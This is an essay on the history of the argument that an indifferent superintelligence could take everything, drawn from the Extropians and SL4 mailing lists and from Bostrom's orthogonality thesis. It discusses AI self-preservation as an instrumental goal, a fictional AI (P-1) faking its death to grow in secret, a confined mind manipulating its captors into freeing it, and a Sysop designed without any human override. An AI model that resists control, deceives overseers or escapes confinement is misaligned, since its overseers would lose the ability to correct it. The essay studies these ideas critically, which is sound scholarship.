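# Why an indifferent superintelligence might take everything: an argument from the transhumanist mailing lists and its later history

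## The mailing lists and their idea of matter as a computer

The argument from indifference holds that a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, could kill everyone without any ill will, because people and the ground they stand on are made of matter that it has another use for. Most introductions to AI risk now include some version of it, usually one about a machine that makes paperclips. Members of two email discussion lists, the Extropians list and its offshoot SL4, did much of the early work on the argument between 1996 and the early 2000s. They wanted superintelligent machines to exist, and some of them meant to build one.

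People on the transhumanist mailing lists imagined a far future in which intelligence would take the planets apart and rebuild them as computers, and they looked forward to it. The later fear that an indifferent superintelligence might take everything relied on the same physics.

### The lists and what survives of them

Perry Metzger started the Extropians list in 1991 and soon turned it over to others. It became the discussion forum of the Extropy Institute, whose president was the philosopher Max More. "Extropy" was the group's word for the opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) defines it as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality and several other good things, and lists "Boundless Expansion", which includes expansion into the universe, first among the movement's five principles. In *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, the list's manager, David McFadzean (1996),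 reposted the welcome message for new subscribers. It lists life extension, cryonics, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and libertarian politics among the usual topics, and warns that anyone who argues for a natural death at sixty can expect to see the argument "refuted, and finally ignored".

The regulars included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI; Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later wrote the book *Superintelligence*; and Robin Hanson, who became an economist known for asking awkward questions. Hal Finney was a programmer interested in electronic cash, Anders Sandberg was studying neuroscience in Sweden, and Robert Bradbury drew up theoretical designs for computers the size of solar systems. Outsiders also took part, including Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who gave the list much of its vocabulary. He joined a debate in September 1998, which survives in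 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*.

SL4 had a narrower focus. According to a member's account, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, Yudkowsky thought that most people could not reason about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already knew, and he founded the list to discuss the fourth and most shocking level. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message to 6 February 2000. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, and moderators kept discussion of the basics off the list.

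It is unclear which of the old Extropians posts are open to the public. In the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), states that subscribers had agreed to keep the discussions from before 1998 private. Wei Dai, a member of the same circles who had just put a copy of the archive online, replied that it contained posts from 1996 and 1997 and asked about the discrepancy. Muehlhauser answered that he "probably got the year wrong."

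Messages from the summer of 1996 indicate that the mailing list became public that July, when it moved to a new server and a public archive began. On 3 August, More (1996) wrote in *Re: History/archive of list* that the list "has always been private, but now it's not". Greg Burch (1998), in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*, puts the move about a year earlier, but he was writing from memory two years later, while More was writing within days. Anyone who posted to the list in 1997 was therefore posting in public.

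The list's first five years are harder to check, because the old rules barred anyone from forwarding a message without its writer's permission. Tim Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, concluded that whatever was of value there was "essentially lost". It was lost only to the public, since More (1996) reported in *Re: Old Extropians Archives* that he had nearly all of it on floppy disks. Hanson (1996), in *Old Extropians Archives*, proposed that one volunteer collect everyone's files and permissions, but sixteen years later lukeprog still called getting those permissions a nearly impossible task. Any claim that someone was "the first" on the list to say something therefore means the first since July 1996. Finney had been posting since August 1991, and More's disks could contain an earlier version of almost any idea.

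*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* presents a recent searchable edition of the list's public messages. The edition holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 writers over roughly eight years, or about 256,000 messages with the successor list included.

### Some vocabulary

List members often called a superintelligence a "Power", after the godlike minds in Vinge's fiction. The singularity was the moment when they expected minds smarter than humans to begin driving events. Max More used the word more loosely, for a time when things change so fast that nobody can foresee life beyond it. Yudkowsky thought the most likely route to the singularity was a seed AI, which people would build to improve its own design repeatedly until it became superintelligent. The first version need not be very bright, as long as it can make a better version.

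The later arguments rely largely on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants because it helps with a final goal. The early texts call these "supergoals" and "subgoals". If a man wants a train ticket so that he can see his daughter, seeing her is his final goal and getting the ticket is an instrumental one. If someone offers him a lift, he no longer cares about the ticket. An agent is indifferent to humans, in the sense used here, if human welfare counts neither for nor against any action when judged by the agent's final goal. Such an agent will not necessarily leave humans alone.

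### Why a rock looked like a waste

Computronium is matter arranged so that it computes as much as physics allows. The word makes sense only if one thinks of ordinary matter as badly arranged, as the list's members did. Sandberg (1999) gave the general reasoning in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a long review of the physics. One can regard everything that intelligent beings do, including thought, art, emotion and trade, as information processing. A person could in principle exist as software, which needs fewer resources than a body and is easier to improve. If both hold, the amount of life a solar system can support depends on how much computing its matter and energy can do, and at present nearly all of that matter and energy does no computing.

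List members measured computing power in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and relied on Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, for estimates of the human brain's power. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, compared the retina with computer-vision programs that do the same job, put the retina at a billion computations per second, and multiplied by ten thousand for the entire brain. That makes 10^13 computations per second, or 10^7 MIPS if each computation counts as one instruction. The same paper allots 3×10^7 MIPS to a human-scale robot, and by 1999 the list was using 10^8, but a tenfold difference hardly matters in what follows.

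List members based their estimate of machine computing power on the work of K. Eric Drexler, whose books on molecular nanotechnology described computers with parts a few atoms across. Their rule of thumb was 10^14 MIPS per cubic centimetre. At 10^8 MIPS per brain, one cubic centimetre, the size of a small sugar lump, has the computing power of a million human brains. A human body has a volume of about 70,000 cubic centimetres, and on these figures the same volume of computronium could run seventy billion minds instead of one.

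### Jupiter brains

The natural next step was to do this to a planet. A "Jupiter brain" is a single computer on the planetary scale or beyond; Sandberg thinks the term came from Metzger, the list's founder. In May 1999 Yudkowsky posted a mock examination paper on the subject ("Questions for Thought and Study"), and a member named Billy Brown sat it. Brown (1999), in *RE: Jupiter brain substrate*, assumed a body 100,000 km across, somewhat smaller than the real Jupiter, with a tenth of its mass doing the computing. The sum goes like this:

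- The radius is 50,000 km, or 5×10^9 cm, so the volume, (4/3)πr³, comes to about 5.2×10^29 cubic centimetres.
- A tenth of that is 5.2×10^28 cubic centimetres of computer.
- At 10^14 MIPS each, the total is 5.2×10^42 MIPS, which Brown rounds to 10^43.

At 10^8 MIPS per brain, that is the computing power of 10^35 human brains. About six billion people were alive in 1999, so each could have had the power of more than 10^25 brains. Brown estimated that a signal would take about a second to cross the computer.

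Brown mistakenly switches from a tenth of the mass to a tenth of the volume, which is harmless if the computers are about as dense as everything else. The size of the body is a bigger problem. Sandberg calculated later that year that a solid ball of diamond collapses under its own weight beyond a radius of about 9,760 km. The permitted radius grows as the density falls, so the body Brown describes, which is five times wider, would have to average a fifth of the density of diamond. That is less dense than water, so the structure would need a great deal of empty space.

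Power is a bigger problem. 10^43 MIPS is 10^49 instructions per second. If the machine had the sun's entire output, each instruction would get about 4×10^-23 joules, dozens of times less than the theoretical minimum for erasing a single bit at room temperature. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might partly get around this limit. Brown saw the difficulty. When asked about energy, he had no estimate to hand and suggested putting a black hole in the middle.

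The discussion was not very solemn. Elsewhere in the same message, Brown sketches still larger machines made from the matter of collapsed stars, each with a thousand solar masses, and adds that "we can support a substantial population just by dismantling the Milky Way". The "we" refers to people like Brown, who hope to become the big minds and would use the galaxy to build their homes.

### Bradbury's shells

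In July 1999 Bradbury told the list in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* that Jupiter brains were obsolete, because a body the size of Jupiter cannot use all the power of a star without melting and would waste most of what it did use on pumping coolant through itself. His alternative was the Matrioshka brain, a set of shells around a star, named after the Russian nesting dolls. The innermost shell runs hot on direct starlight, and each shell outside it runs at a lower temperature on the waste heat from the one inside. Each is made of whatever kind of computronium, or computing material, works best at its temperature. Bradbury estimated that a single shell might use about 30 per cent of the star's energy, and the nested set 80 to 90 per cent.

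He put the result at 10^15 to 10^16 times the thinking capacity of the entire human population. For six billion people, that is at most about 10^26 brains, far fewer than Brown's 10^35, even though his machine uses up a whole star system and Brown's only one planet. The two men may have measured thought differently, but a gap that wide is to be expected when Brown's estimate is based on volume and his on energy. The choice of limit affects what a superintelligence would want with the Earth. If volume is the limit, every lump of rock is worth having for itself, but if energy is the limit, the star is worth the most and planets are worth taking for their materials.

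### Moravec's hope

Moravec best captures the mood in his 1994 paper. He predicts that robots will advance from the intelligence of reptiles to that of humans by about 2040, and that machines will then work ever faster and on an ever smaller scale until "coarse physical nature has been converted to fine-grained purposeful thought". He regards these machines as humanity's worthy successor, or as humanity itself in a new form.

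People who stay human do fairly well in this future, for a time. Robot companies pay taxes that fund a pension for everyone, and strict laws built into the companies' software keep the Earth safe. Growth continues without limit in space, but Moravec adds that a mind there that falls behind its neighbours will probably be "eaten" by them, and they will use its matter, energy and useful thoughts for their own goals. Humans who stay too long on Earth may routinely be eaten too. He compares the few who might escape to newly hatched turtles scrambling to the sea while birds hunt them.

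Moravec thus describes the danger two years before the public archive opens. He still thinks conversion ought to happen, and he regards the losses as the sort that evolution has always had. The same facts become an argument against building the machines only for someone who cares more about the turtles than he does. *Computronium* (JoshuaFox, 2012) counts Yudkowsky before 2001 among those whose theories valued intelligence for its own sake and who might therefore have welcomed the conversion of all matter.

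### Earlier warnings, and the difference between goo and a goal

Long before this, in 1970, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that if machines replaced humanity, their society might carry on in a complex and interesting manner and yet "it would all apparently be pointless". lukeprog quotes the passage as an example of pointless goals, but this misreads it. Good was worried that the machines might not be conscious, in which case nobody would be there to find their society interesting. He gave such a world a value of zero, and even thought it preferable to many human societies, whose misery put them below zero. The passage does not include the separate idea of a machine that turns the planet into something silly.

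Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity was closer to the lists' concerns. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon after. He also argued that confining such a mind would fail, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its captors would eventually give them "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free.

The most vivid precedent for losing the planet as raw material was the scenario that became known as "grey goo", from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book on the list's recommended reading for newcomers. It described tiny machines that copy themselves out of whatever they touch. If some escaped and could live on ordinary organic matter, they might reduce the biosphere to dust in days. The machines have no intelligence or goals. They copy themselves because of how they are built, much as a fire spreads through dry grass,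 and they stop when they meet something they cannot digest. Defending against them is a matter of chemistry and containment.

An agent with a goal compares where its possible actions would lead and picks among them. It may also consume the planet, but only if that serves the goal better than leaving the planet alone, and it treats a barrier as another problem to solve. In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program changes from something like goo into this kind of agent. By lukeprog's account, P-1 begins as a worm that can learn to break into new computers and spread. It then finds ways to make itself smarter, protects itself, gathers resources, and fakes its own death so that it can keep growing in secret, which goo could not do because it has no plans to conceal.

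## The view that greater intelligence would bring better morals

A program that plans, as P-1 does, is dangerous only if it has a dangerous goal. From 1996 to about 2000, Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence would not keep such a goal for long. He held that there are facts about right and wrong, and that a mind far smarter than a human would discover them and act on them, so its builders would not need to make it kind. He later rejected this view completely, and the reply to it became one of the two main premises of the argument from indifference.

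### Where the view came from

In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), Yudkowsky traces the view to a disagreement with his parents, who told him that experience and maturity mattered more than intelligence. He decided that anyone who played intelligence down did not understand it. In 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which smart minds build smarter ones, and immediately decided to spend his life bringing it about. When someone asked how he knew the result would be moral, he thought the answer was obvious. He had worked out his own ethics by thinking, and nobody could teach a chimpanzee the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people who each look after themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He concluded that superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality".

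The chimpanzee example shows only that some ethics requires a certain amount of intelligence, which is also true of some wrongdoing, such as pension fraud.

In November 1996 Yudkowsky announced an essay, "Staring into the Singularity", to the Extropians list. In the announcement, *Sites* (1996), he promised readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. It was presumably "interim" because smarter minds would find the real one. Two weeks later, in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), he quoted the essay's definition of smartness, which covers what a person finds obvious, what they can see as obvious in hindsight, what they can invent and what they can comprehend. These are all kinds of understanding, and the definition doesn't include what the person wants.

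The same message quotes an objection from a member who went by Twirlip. Yudkowsky had apparently extrapolated upwards from how brain damage reduces what people can grasp. Twirlip replied that the curve of understanding "could plateau at some universal point", beyond which greater minds would agree with lesser ones about what matters.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's writings of these years contain four premises.

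1. Some things are right and others wrong as a matter of fact, for every mind, whatever that mind happens to want.
2. Humans do not see these facts clearly, but a much smarter mind would discover them.
3. A mind that knows what is right will want to do it. This is the step from knowing to wanting.
4. Doing what is right includes treating humans well.

If all four hold, a superintelligence will treat humans well even if its builders gave no thought to the matter.

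Most people talk roughly as if the first premise were true. Someone who calls torture wrong does not usually mean that it is wrong only for people who dislike it.

Yudkowsky's best support for the second is historical. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), a statement of belief for people who wanted to bring about the singularity, he pointed out that a Neanderthal could not have followed the argument he was making. Everyone he could look back on, including his own past selves, would have got it wrong, so he expected that at least as many fundamental arguments remained to be found. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he noted that the human brain had not changed in fifty thousand years. If people with the same brains got from hunting bands to printing presses, a better brain ought to get much further. In *Re: purpose of AIs* (1999), he wanted a machine smarter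 than people in every field "from science to philosophy", so that "the AI is a better judge than we are".

There is also some support for the step from knowing what is right to wanting to do it. Seeing that an act is cruel normally comes with some reluctance to do it, and a person who agrees that it is wrong but feels no reluctance seems not to have fully understood. People often do what they know is wrong, but a defender can blame this on hunger, jealousy and other desires that evolution gave them and that a machine need not have. Yudkowsky says in the FAQ that an AI that starts with a blank slate for a goal system could reason its way to a goal. Such an AI would have no other desires to keep it from acting on its moral knowledge.

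But a mind with no goals has no reason to start reasoning about morality. If it does start, its programmers have given it at least the goal of finding out what is right and specified what would count as finding it. If they specified this wrongly, the mind would search for something other than what is right.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook, but it was the first one Yudkowsky came to doubt. By September 1998, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical but no longer sure that this ruled out taking people apart for "spare atoms". A year later, in *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) said that he wanted to "serve the ultimate good", which he hoped would turn out to be endless growth for every human being. The April 2001 revision of the Principles describes it as "probably true" that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, but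 "unknown" whether its ethics would look like kindness and love.

He did not conclude that people should hold off building it. If the superintelligences had no use for humanity, he suggested, they might be right, and humans who understood the issues as well as they did "would agree and commit suicide". Without the fourth premise, the argument implies only that whatever the machine does to people will be correct, not that people will be safe.

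### Forste's two questions

Eric Watt Forste, another member of the list, questioned the view in October 1997. Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario* (1997), quotes him at length. Forste first asked whether minds after the singularity would need scarce physical resources for their projects. He suspected that they would, and that much of ordinary economics would therefore still apply to them.

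Yudkowsky answered that applying present-day economics to post-singularity entities (PSEs) would be like NASA using Aristotle's physics, or at best Newton's. "The PSEs can figure out their own damn economic theory," he wrote. This doesn't answer the question, because NASA has far better physics than Aristotle did and still has to pay for fuel. If the new minds have more uses for matter than they have matter, they will need some way to decide who gets it, and on Yudkowsky's view they would use their ethics. He had no way of knowing how those ethics would lead them to treat a planet with people on it.

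Forste also questioned the second premise. He thought it reasonable that right and wrong objectively exist and that people do not have adequate access to them, but he asked why anyone should assume that a future mind would do any better.

Yudkowsky asked whether such a mind might grasp general relativity intuitively, as a human with a redesigned visual cortex perhaps could. He thought even Einstein had needed the Michelson-Morley experiment on the speed of light to point him the right way, and so had in a sense "looked in the back of the book". Yudkowsky suggested that the experience of pleasure might be the same kind of clue about right and wrong, though this struck him as difficult. He thought someone who cannot see an answer should try to become smarter before giving up. He admitted that reality might be "closed with respect to ethics", and that he had no way of telling.

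This is a fair reason to try, but it gives much less reason to expect success, because physics had experiments whose results could surprise everybody, and neither man could name one for ethics. Forste doubted that the machine would know what is right, but neither man discussed whether knowing it would make the machine want to do it. Both wrote as if it would.

### Why the chance of being wrong seemed not to matter

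Yudkowsky had a second argument for people who doubted that anything is right or wrong. He reconstructs it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), where he calls his younger self "Eliezer1997". He had reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome has a value of zero, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do.

In symbols, let p be the probability that some outcomes really are better than others, and let G be the amount of real good that building a superintelligence would then add. The expected gain from building it is

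p × G + (1 − p) × 0 = pG.

As long as p is above zero and G is positive, building the machine is the better choice, however likely it is that life is meaningless. The same reasoning was applied to warnings that the machine would wipe out humanity. If wiping out humanity was right, nobody should object, and if nothing was right, nobody had grounds to object.

The dilemma leaves out the most important case, in which killing everyone is wrong and the machine does it anyway. Yudkowsky could leave it out only because he already assumed that a mind that knows what is right will do what is right. The formula has the same gap, because if knowing what is right does not lead to wanting it, G can be an enormous negative number even if moral facts exist, and the calculation then comes out against building the machine. The second argument was meant to protect the first from doubt, but it relies on the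 first one's weakest premise.

In 2008 Yudkowsky named this assumption as the main flaw. He had thought of "should" as something that compels any mind that derives it, and had assumed that this was what people mean by "right". He had also treated utility as a kind of substance, and meaninglessness as its absence. But if every outcome were worth 100, the choice between them would matter no more than if every outcome were worth zero.

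He also recalls his answer to the old objection that no "ought" follows from premises that contain only an "is". He had said that the objection has the same form as the argument that a cause can come only from another cause, which would prove that nothing exists. He therefore grouped morality with existence and consciousness as hard problems that humans were not equipped to solve, and that a superintelligence might solve with new physics. He had at least noticed that the problem of morality was hard, but he took its difficulty as a reason to hurry.

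He wrote these recollections after he had come to hold the opposite view, and he warns that he does not trust his reconstruction and found his old writings too painful to reread. Messages from the time mostly support his account. The 1997 reply to Forste contains the remark about pleasure, and in the 1998 message he calls his dedication "fairly unaffected" by probabilities anywhere between 0 and 90 per cent, which is roughly what the formula implies.

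### How Yudkowsky gave it up

The first doubt that Yudkowsky acted on came in 2000, and he describes it in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008). It occurred to him that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. On his own premises he could ignore this, since in a meaningless world it would not be right to respect anyone's preferences. But people with such preferences would have a reason to oppose his project and back a rival one, and he hated the idea of a fight over the singularity. He also thought of Brian Atkins, whose money had started the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. Atkins would probably prefer not to die whether or not life had meaning, and it seemed wrong to take his money for a project that ignored that preference.

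Yudkowsky had noticed that the formula's second term is zero only for someone who cares about nothing except objective value, because for everyone else it includes their own deaths.

Yudkowsky set out to give the AI a fallback morality to follow if it found no moral facts. He then had to work out how to write a morality into a machine, instead of leaving the difficult part for the machine to figure out. He thinks this practice did more to change his mind than his reason for starting. By 2001, according to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he was recommending "Friendly AI", his name for AI designed to be good for people, "just to be sure".

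He abandoned the old view in late 2002, when he began to think of a mind as a physical process that steers the future. Such a process has a model that predicts the outcomes of possible actions, and a utility function that ranks those outcomes. With a different ranking, the same process would steer just as effectively toward a different outcome. As he put it, "smart was no longer a property, but an engine". Greater intelligence would make the process better at reaching the outcomes it ranks highly, but would not make the ranking more moral.

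With this picture in mind, he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done, to the extent that they were coherent. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that he had always believed the singularity would be too smart to go wrong, even after he began work on Friendly AI. He now understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", no matter how good his arguments for going ahead had been. He concluded that he was not ready to write the code and had to stop.

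In the 1998 message he was already willing to see all of humanity die, and asked whether that was so horrible if the dying gave birth to "something greater". By 2002 he was no longer sure that there would be something greater. A superintelligence could kill everyone because of a mistake in its design, and its intelligence would not lead it to correct the mistake.

### The orthogonality thesis

Members of SL4 were arguing the same point a few years later. In *Re: What would an AGI be interested in?* (2006), one member quotes another who thought it unreasonable to imagine a truly superintelligent being with a useless goal, and replies, "Useless to you, important to it." The member who replied says that no goal is meaningful in itself and that there are only goals that minds of a particular structure happen to like.

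Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave this idea its standard form and its name, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, so moving along one takes you no distance along the other. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. An AI could use that skill to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi for ever. He thinks such an AI would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

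He first warns that people easily assume intelligence comes with roughly human motives, because in humans it always does. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different minds, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An AI could be stranger than an alien, since the alien would at least have evolved and would probably care about food, injury and offspring.

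Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Some desire has to be there as well. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral fact there is and remain unmoved, which would break the step from knowing to wanting. But Bostrom does not want the thesis to depend on a disputed theory, and he gives three ways in which it could be true even if Hume was wrong:

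- Moral beliefs might motivate an agent to some degree, while a strong enough standing desire for something else overrides them.
- An agent might become as intelligent as you like without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- An agent might be built so strangely that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires, and still pursue whatever goal its makers gave it.

The thesis is therefore compatible with moral facts, even ones that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, because a machine might plan very well and still lack whatever faculty full understanding requires. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains as most people do, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and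 perhaps it is, but the man could still be very good at planning, including at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays.

There are exceptions to the rule that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. A very stupid system may not have room for a complicated goal, and a clever one whose goal is to be stupid may not stay clever for long. The second exception suggests a partial defence of the older view that greater intelligence brings better morals. Minds that improve themselves might gradually lose the goals that get in the way of improvement, until the minds that remain all value intelligence, or at least don't mind having more of it. This may well happen, but it wouldn't remove indifference to humans, which doesn't get in the way of improvement.

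The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. The young Yudkowsky had claimed that intelligence *necessarily* brings morality, and the possibility of even one intelligent but indifferent machine is enough to refute that. Someone could still accept the thesis and predict that the smarter machines people actually build will *usually* turn out kinder.

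### Two meanings of "intelligence"

A defender of the early view can object that Bostrom's conclusion follows from how he defines intelligence. If intelligence means skill at getting what one wants, it does not determine what one wants. But the machine Yudkowsky described in 1999 was also supposed to surpass people at philosophy, and a machine that cannot understand moral facts would not have done so.

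The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a related objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021). They say the usual argument for the risk has two premises: that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise needs general intelligence, of the kind humans have, while the second needs only the narrower ability to choose means to a given end. They conclude that the argument is invalid if "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, and that otherwise at least one premise is false. Müller and Cannon accept that an AI with only the narrower kind of intelligence could still cause very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

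A machine that can think about anything can think about whether counting sand is worth the trouble, and a person who thought hard about that would probably stop counting.

The most direct answer is to use the narrow sense of "intelligence" in both premises. To escape human control, a machine has to predict what people will do, make plans and carry them out, in many fields and better than its opponents. This is skill at achieving goals, and it remains only that however many fields it covers. Bostrom had allowed for this answer in 2012, when he wrote that systems which fail demanding standards of rationality could be "nevertheless very powerful".

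A machine whose goal is to count sand can ask whether the counting is worthwhile, but it has to judge by its present goal. By that standard, giving up counting would be bad because less sand would get counted. Bostrom argues that an agent will normally try to keep its final goals for this reason. A person, by contrast, can think about a pointless hobby and give it up because they also want friends, rest and a life they can respect, and they judge the hobby by those.

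Bostrom allows exceptions here too. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or because it already wants to become compassionate. He also observes that people let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are. If a machine's goals were as vague and as tangled up with its beliefs as a person's, thinking might change them a good deal. Müller and Cannon have a point here, which the simple picture of an engine and a steering wheel leaves out. But the changes would start from whatever the machine already cared about. A machine that began with some concern for people might reason its way to more of it, as humans sometimes have, but one that cared only about the sand would have no such concern to build on.

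## The view that any surviving mind would compete for control

A list member who wrote as den Otter thought that a superintelligence would be dangerous whatever its goals, because it would have to survive to achieve them. Survival requires control over one's surroundings, he reasoned, and other intelligent beings reduce that control. He concluded that a superintelligence would treat humans as rivals, and that a prudent person should be uploaded (copied into a computer) before anyone built a superintelligence. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on and off from March 1999 to March 2000.

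### Crocker's ethic

Lee Daniel Crocker, another member, had started from a similar premise two years earlier but reached a friendlier conclusion. In *An extropian ethic (was Ecology)* (1997), he tried to derive a whole morality from one value, the continuation of his own consciousness. He argued that staying conscious uses up finite resources, so competition for them is inevitable. Because other complex beings would use resources at his expense if they could, he concluded that he should study them and build technologies to defend himself.

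Crocker nevertheless ends by recommending free trade and benevolence. He reasons from the premise that his own complexity is finite. No individual can find and exploit every resource alone, so each has to specialise, and property and trade are the best way to share things out. He allows force in self-defence but not for greed.

Yudkowsky replied the same day, but only to the step about defence. He argued that by this logic a Power ought to stomp on Crocker before he could do anything about it, and so should anyone else who heard of his plans. Yudkowsky preferred to assume that any two sufficiently intelligent beings would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. His reply was unfair to Crocker, since both men ended up recommending free markets. But he was right that announcing that everyone else is a threat gives them a reason to strike first.

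Crocker's premise about finite complexity is true of humans but might not be true of a mind that can add to itself at will. Den Otter's argument is roughly Crocker's without that premise.

### Den Otter's argument

In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), den Otter wrote that any Power other than oneself is an unacceptable threat, because humans cannot predict it and would be completely at its mercy. This included uploaded humans. Even the most benevolent person, he told another member, could turn into a genocidal Power after the change. He would therefore delay the singularity at almost any cost until he could become a Power himself. (In the same thread, Brown and Bostrom discussed the different worry that a superintelligence might use people as raw material.)

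He gave more of his reasons that July, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted at length. He argued that a superintelligence would respect humans about as much as humans respect ants. Evolution gave people altruism and honour because they are weak and have to cooperate, and a mind that didn't need to cooperate would get rid of both. Humans would then be "annoying microbes which can spawn competition". They are no match for a superintelligence, but they could build another or become one.

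Max More objected that den Otter was assuming a zero-sum world. By the same reasoning, he argued, adults should keep children ignorant and rich countries should fear Africa catching up, even though that would greatly increase the world's output of ideas and goods. He thought uploaded humans would be more people to trade with.

Den Otter answered that a superintelligence would have no use for trading partners. If it had a problem it could build more computing modules, and if it got lonely it could edit out the loneliness. Peers would therefore offer it no benefit, and their overall value would be negative because they may have conflicting goals and would use resources it might want.

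More's examples don't settle the matter, because they all involve people, who cannot make a new colleague whenever they need one. But if the superintelligence can solve its problems by making more minds, as den Otter argues, it has to be sure that none of them becomes a peer.

Den Otter set out the argument most fully in March 2000. He argued that survival requires control, "the more the better", and that a mind by definition has less control where other intelligent beings are involved. A superintelligence would therefore rank those beings by threat and benefit and act accordingly. He made exceptions only for beings certain to remain insignificant and for those that would agree with the superintelligence completely and permanently.

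### Is self-preservation just a human habit?

Yudkowsky thought den Otter was attributing a primate's motives to an AI. People favour themselves, he argued, because evolution selected individuals who did, and an AI would not have that history. In July 1999 he called altruism "the default state of intelligence", by which he meant doing what is right, not being nice to people. By March 2000 he was making the narrower claim that an AI was as likely to be biased towards some quark as towards itself.

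In January 2000 Yudkowsky had applied the same worry to den Otter's own plan. He argued that if becoming a Power might destroy a person's concern for others, it might just as easily destroy his concern for himself. The uploaded den Otter could then overwrite himself with something more efficient, and would not mind doing it.

Den Otter replied that survival is more basic than altruism. A mind has to exist to do or experience anything it wants, so it has a reason to survive even if evolution never gave it an instinct to. He was right, and later writers built a general argument about self-preservation and resources on the same point.

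But den Otter also called such a mind "selfish", which does not follow. A machine that stays alive to make shoes will let itself be destroyed if that results in more shoes. He nearly said so himself when he described survival as a "super-subgoal", necessary for all other goals but rather pointless for its own sake. Yet he still expected a mind with almost any goal to reason its way to complete selfishness.

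### Which danger would come first

The two men also disagreed about timing. In July 1999, den Otter quoted Yudkowsky's dates as 2015 for nanotechnology, 2020 for superhuman AI and 2040 for uploading. Yudkowsky expected a war fought with nanotechnology to destroy the planet unless something smarter than humans arrived first. He worked on AI because he expected it to come before uploading. He wrote that he would have been "a big uploading fan" if the order had been different.

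Den Otter thought war was a much smaller danger than a hostile superintelligence, which would kill everyone. He argued that nobody had fought a nuclear war in the fifty years since the weapons were invented, and that even a full-scale one would probably leave most people alive. People could escape nanotechnology by fleeing into space, or fight it with their own. He added that if death was the most likely outcome anyway, ten more years of life were worth having.

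By the end of 2015, nobody had built the self-copying machines needed for the war Yudkowsky warned of, so den Otter was right not to be rushed by it. His own plan did no better, because it works only if uploading comes first, and AI has advanced much faster than uploading, as Yudkowsky said it would.

### The Sysop

In March 2000 Yudkowsky reopened the debate with a proposal. The two men already agreed that an AI's motives were a coinflip and that nobody could force a sufficiently advanced mind to obey. But in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) thought that if advanced minds do not all arrive at the same goals, it should be possible to build one that kept following its original instructions for lack of anything better to do. He called it the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a shared computer.

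The Sysop would offer everyone the chance to upload and upgrade, and would prevent them from harming one another. To do this, it would have to stay more intelligent than any of them, and it would probably also control their access to the physical world. An uploaded mind that wanted to move some matter would have to ask the Sysop, just as a computer program has to save files through the operating system, which can refuse the request. The Sysop would allow the action unless it broke the Sysop's rules. Yudkowsky doubted that this would feel like a restriction.

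Den Otter compared the Sysop to a government that puts a chip in everyone's head to correct their behaviour, which the list's libertarians would hardly accept. He also asked who would monitor it. Yudkowsky had considered giving the programmers an override, but decided that the social anxiety caused by planning for one would outweigh the danger of not having it. The programmers would have to "get it right the first time", by which he meant a design that could tolerate flaws. He added that anyone the Sysop did not kill in the first few hours would be safe for ever. Den Otter replied that a few hours might be thousands of years to a mind that fast, long enough for it to change.

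Yudkowsky's answer to the question about monitoring is poor. Without an override, only the Sysop can correct its own flaws, and a flaw might be in the part that does the correcting.

### Thirty per cent against a tenth of one per cent

On 14 March Yudkowsky tried to settle the matter by arguing that the Sysop had at least a 30 per cent chance of working, while uploading without a Sysop had at most a 0.1 per cent chance of working for any particular person. "Those are the facts," he wrote, adding that everything else was irrelevant. When den Otter asked where the figures came from, Yudkowsky replied that he had pulled the 30 per cent "out of thin air".

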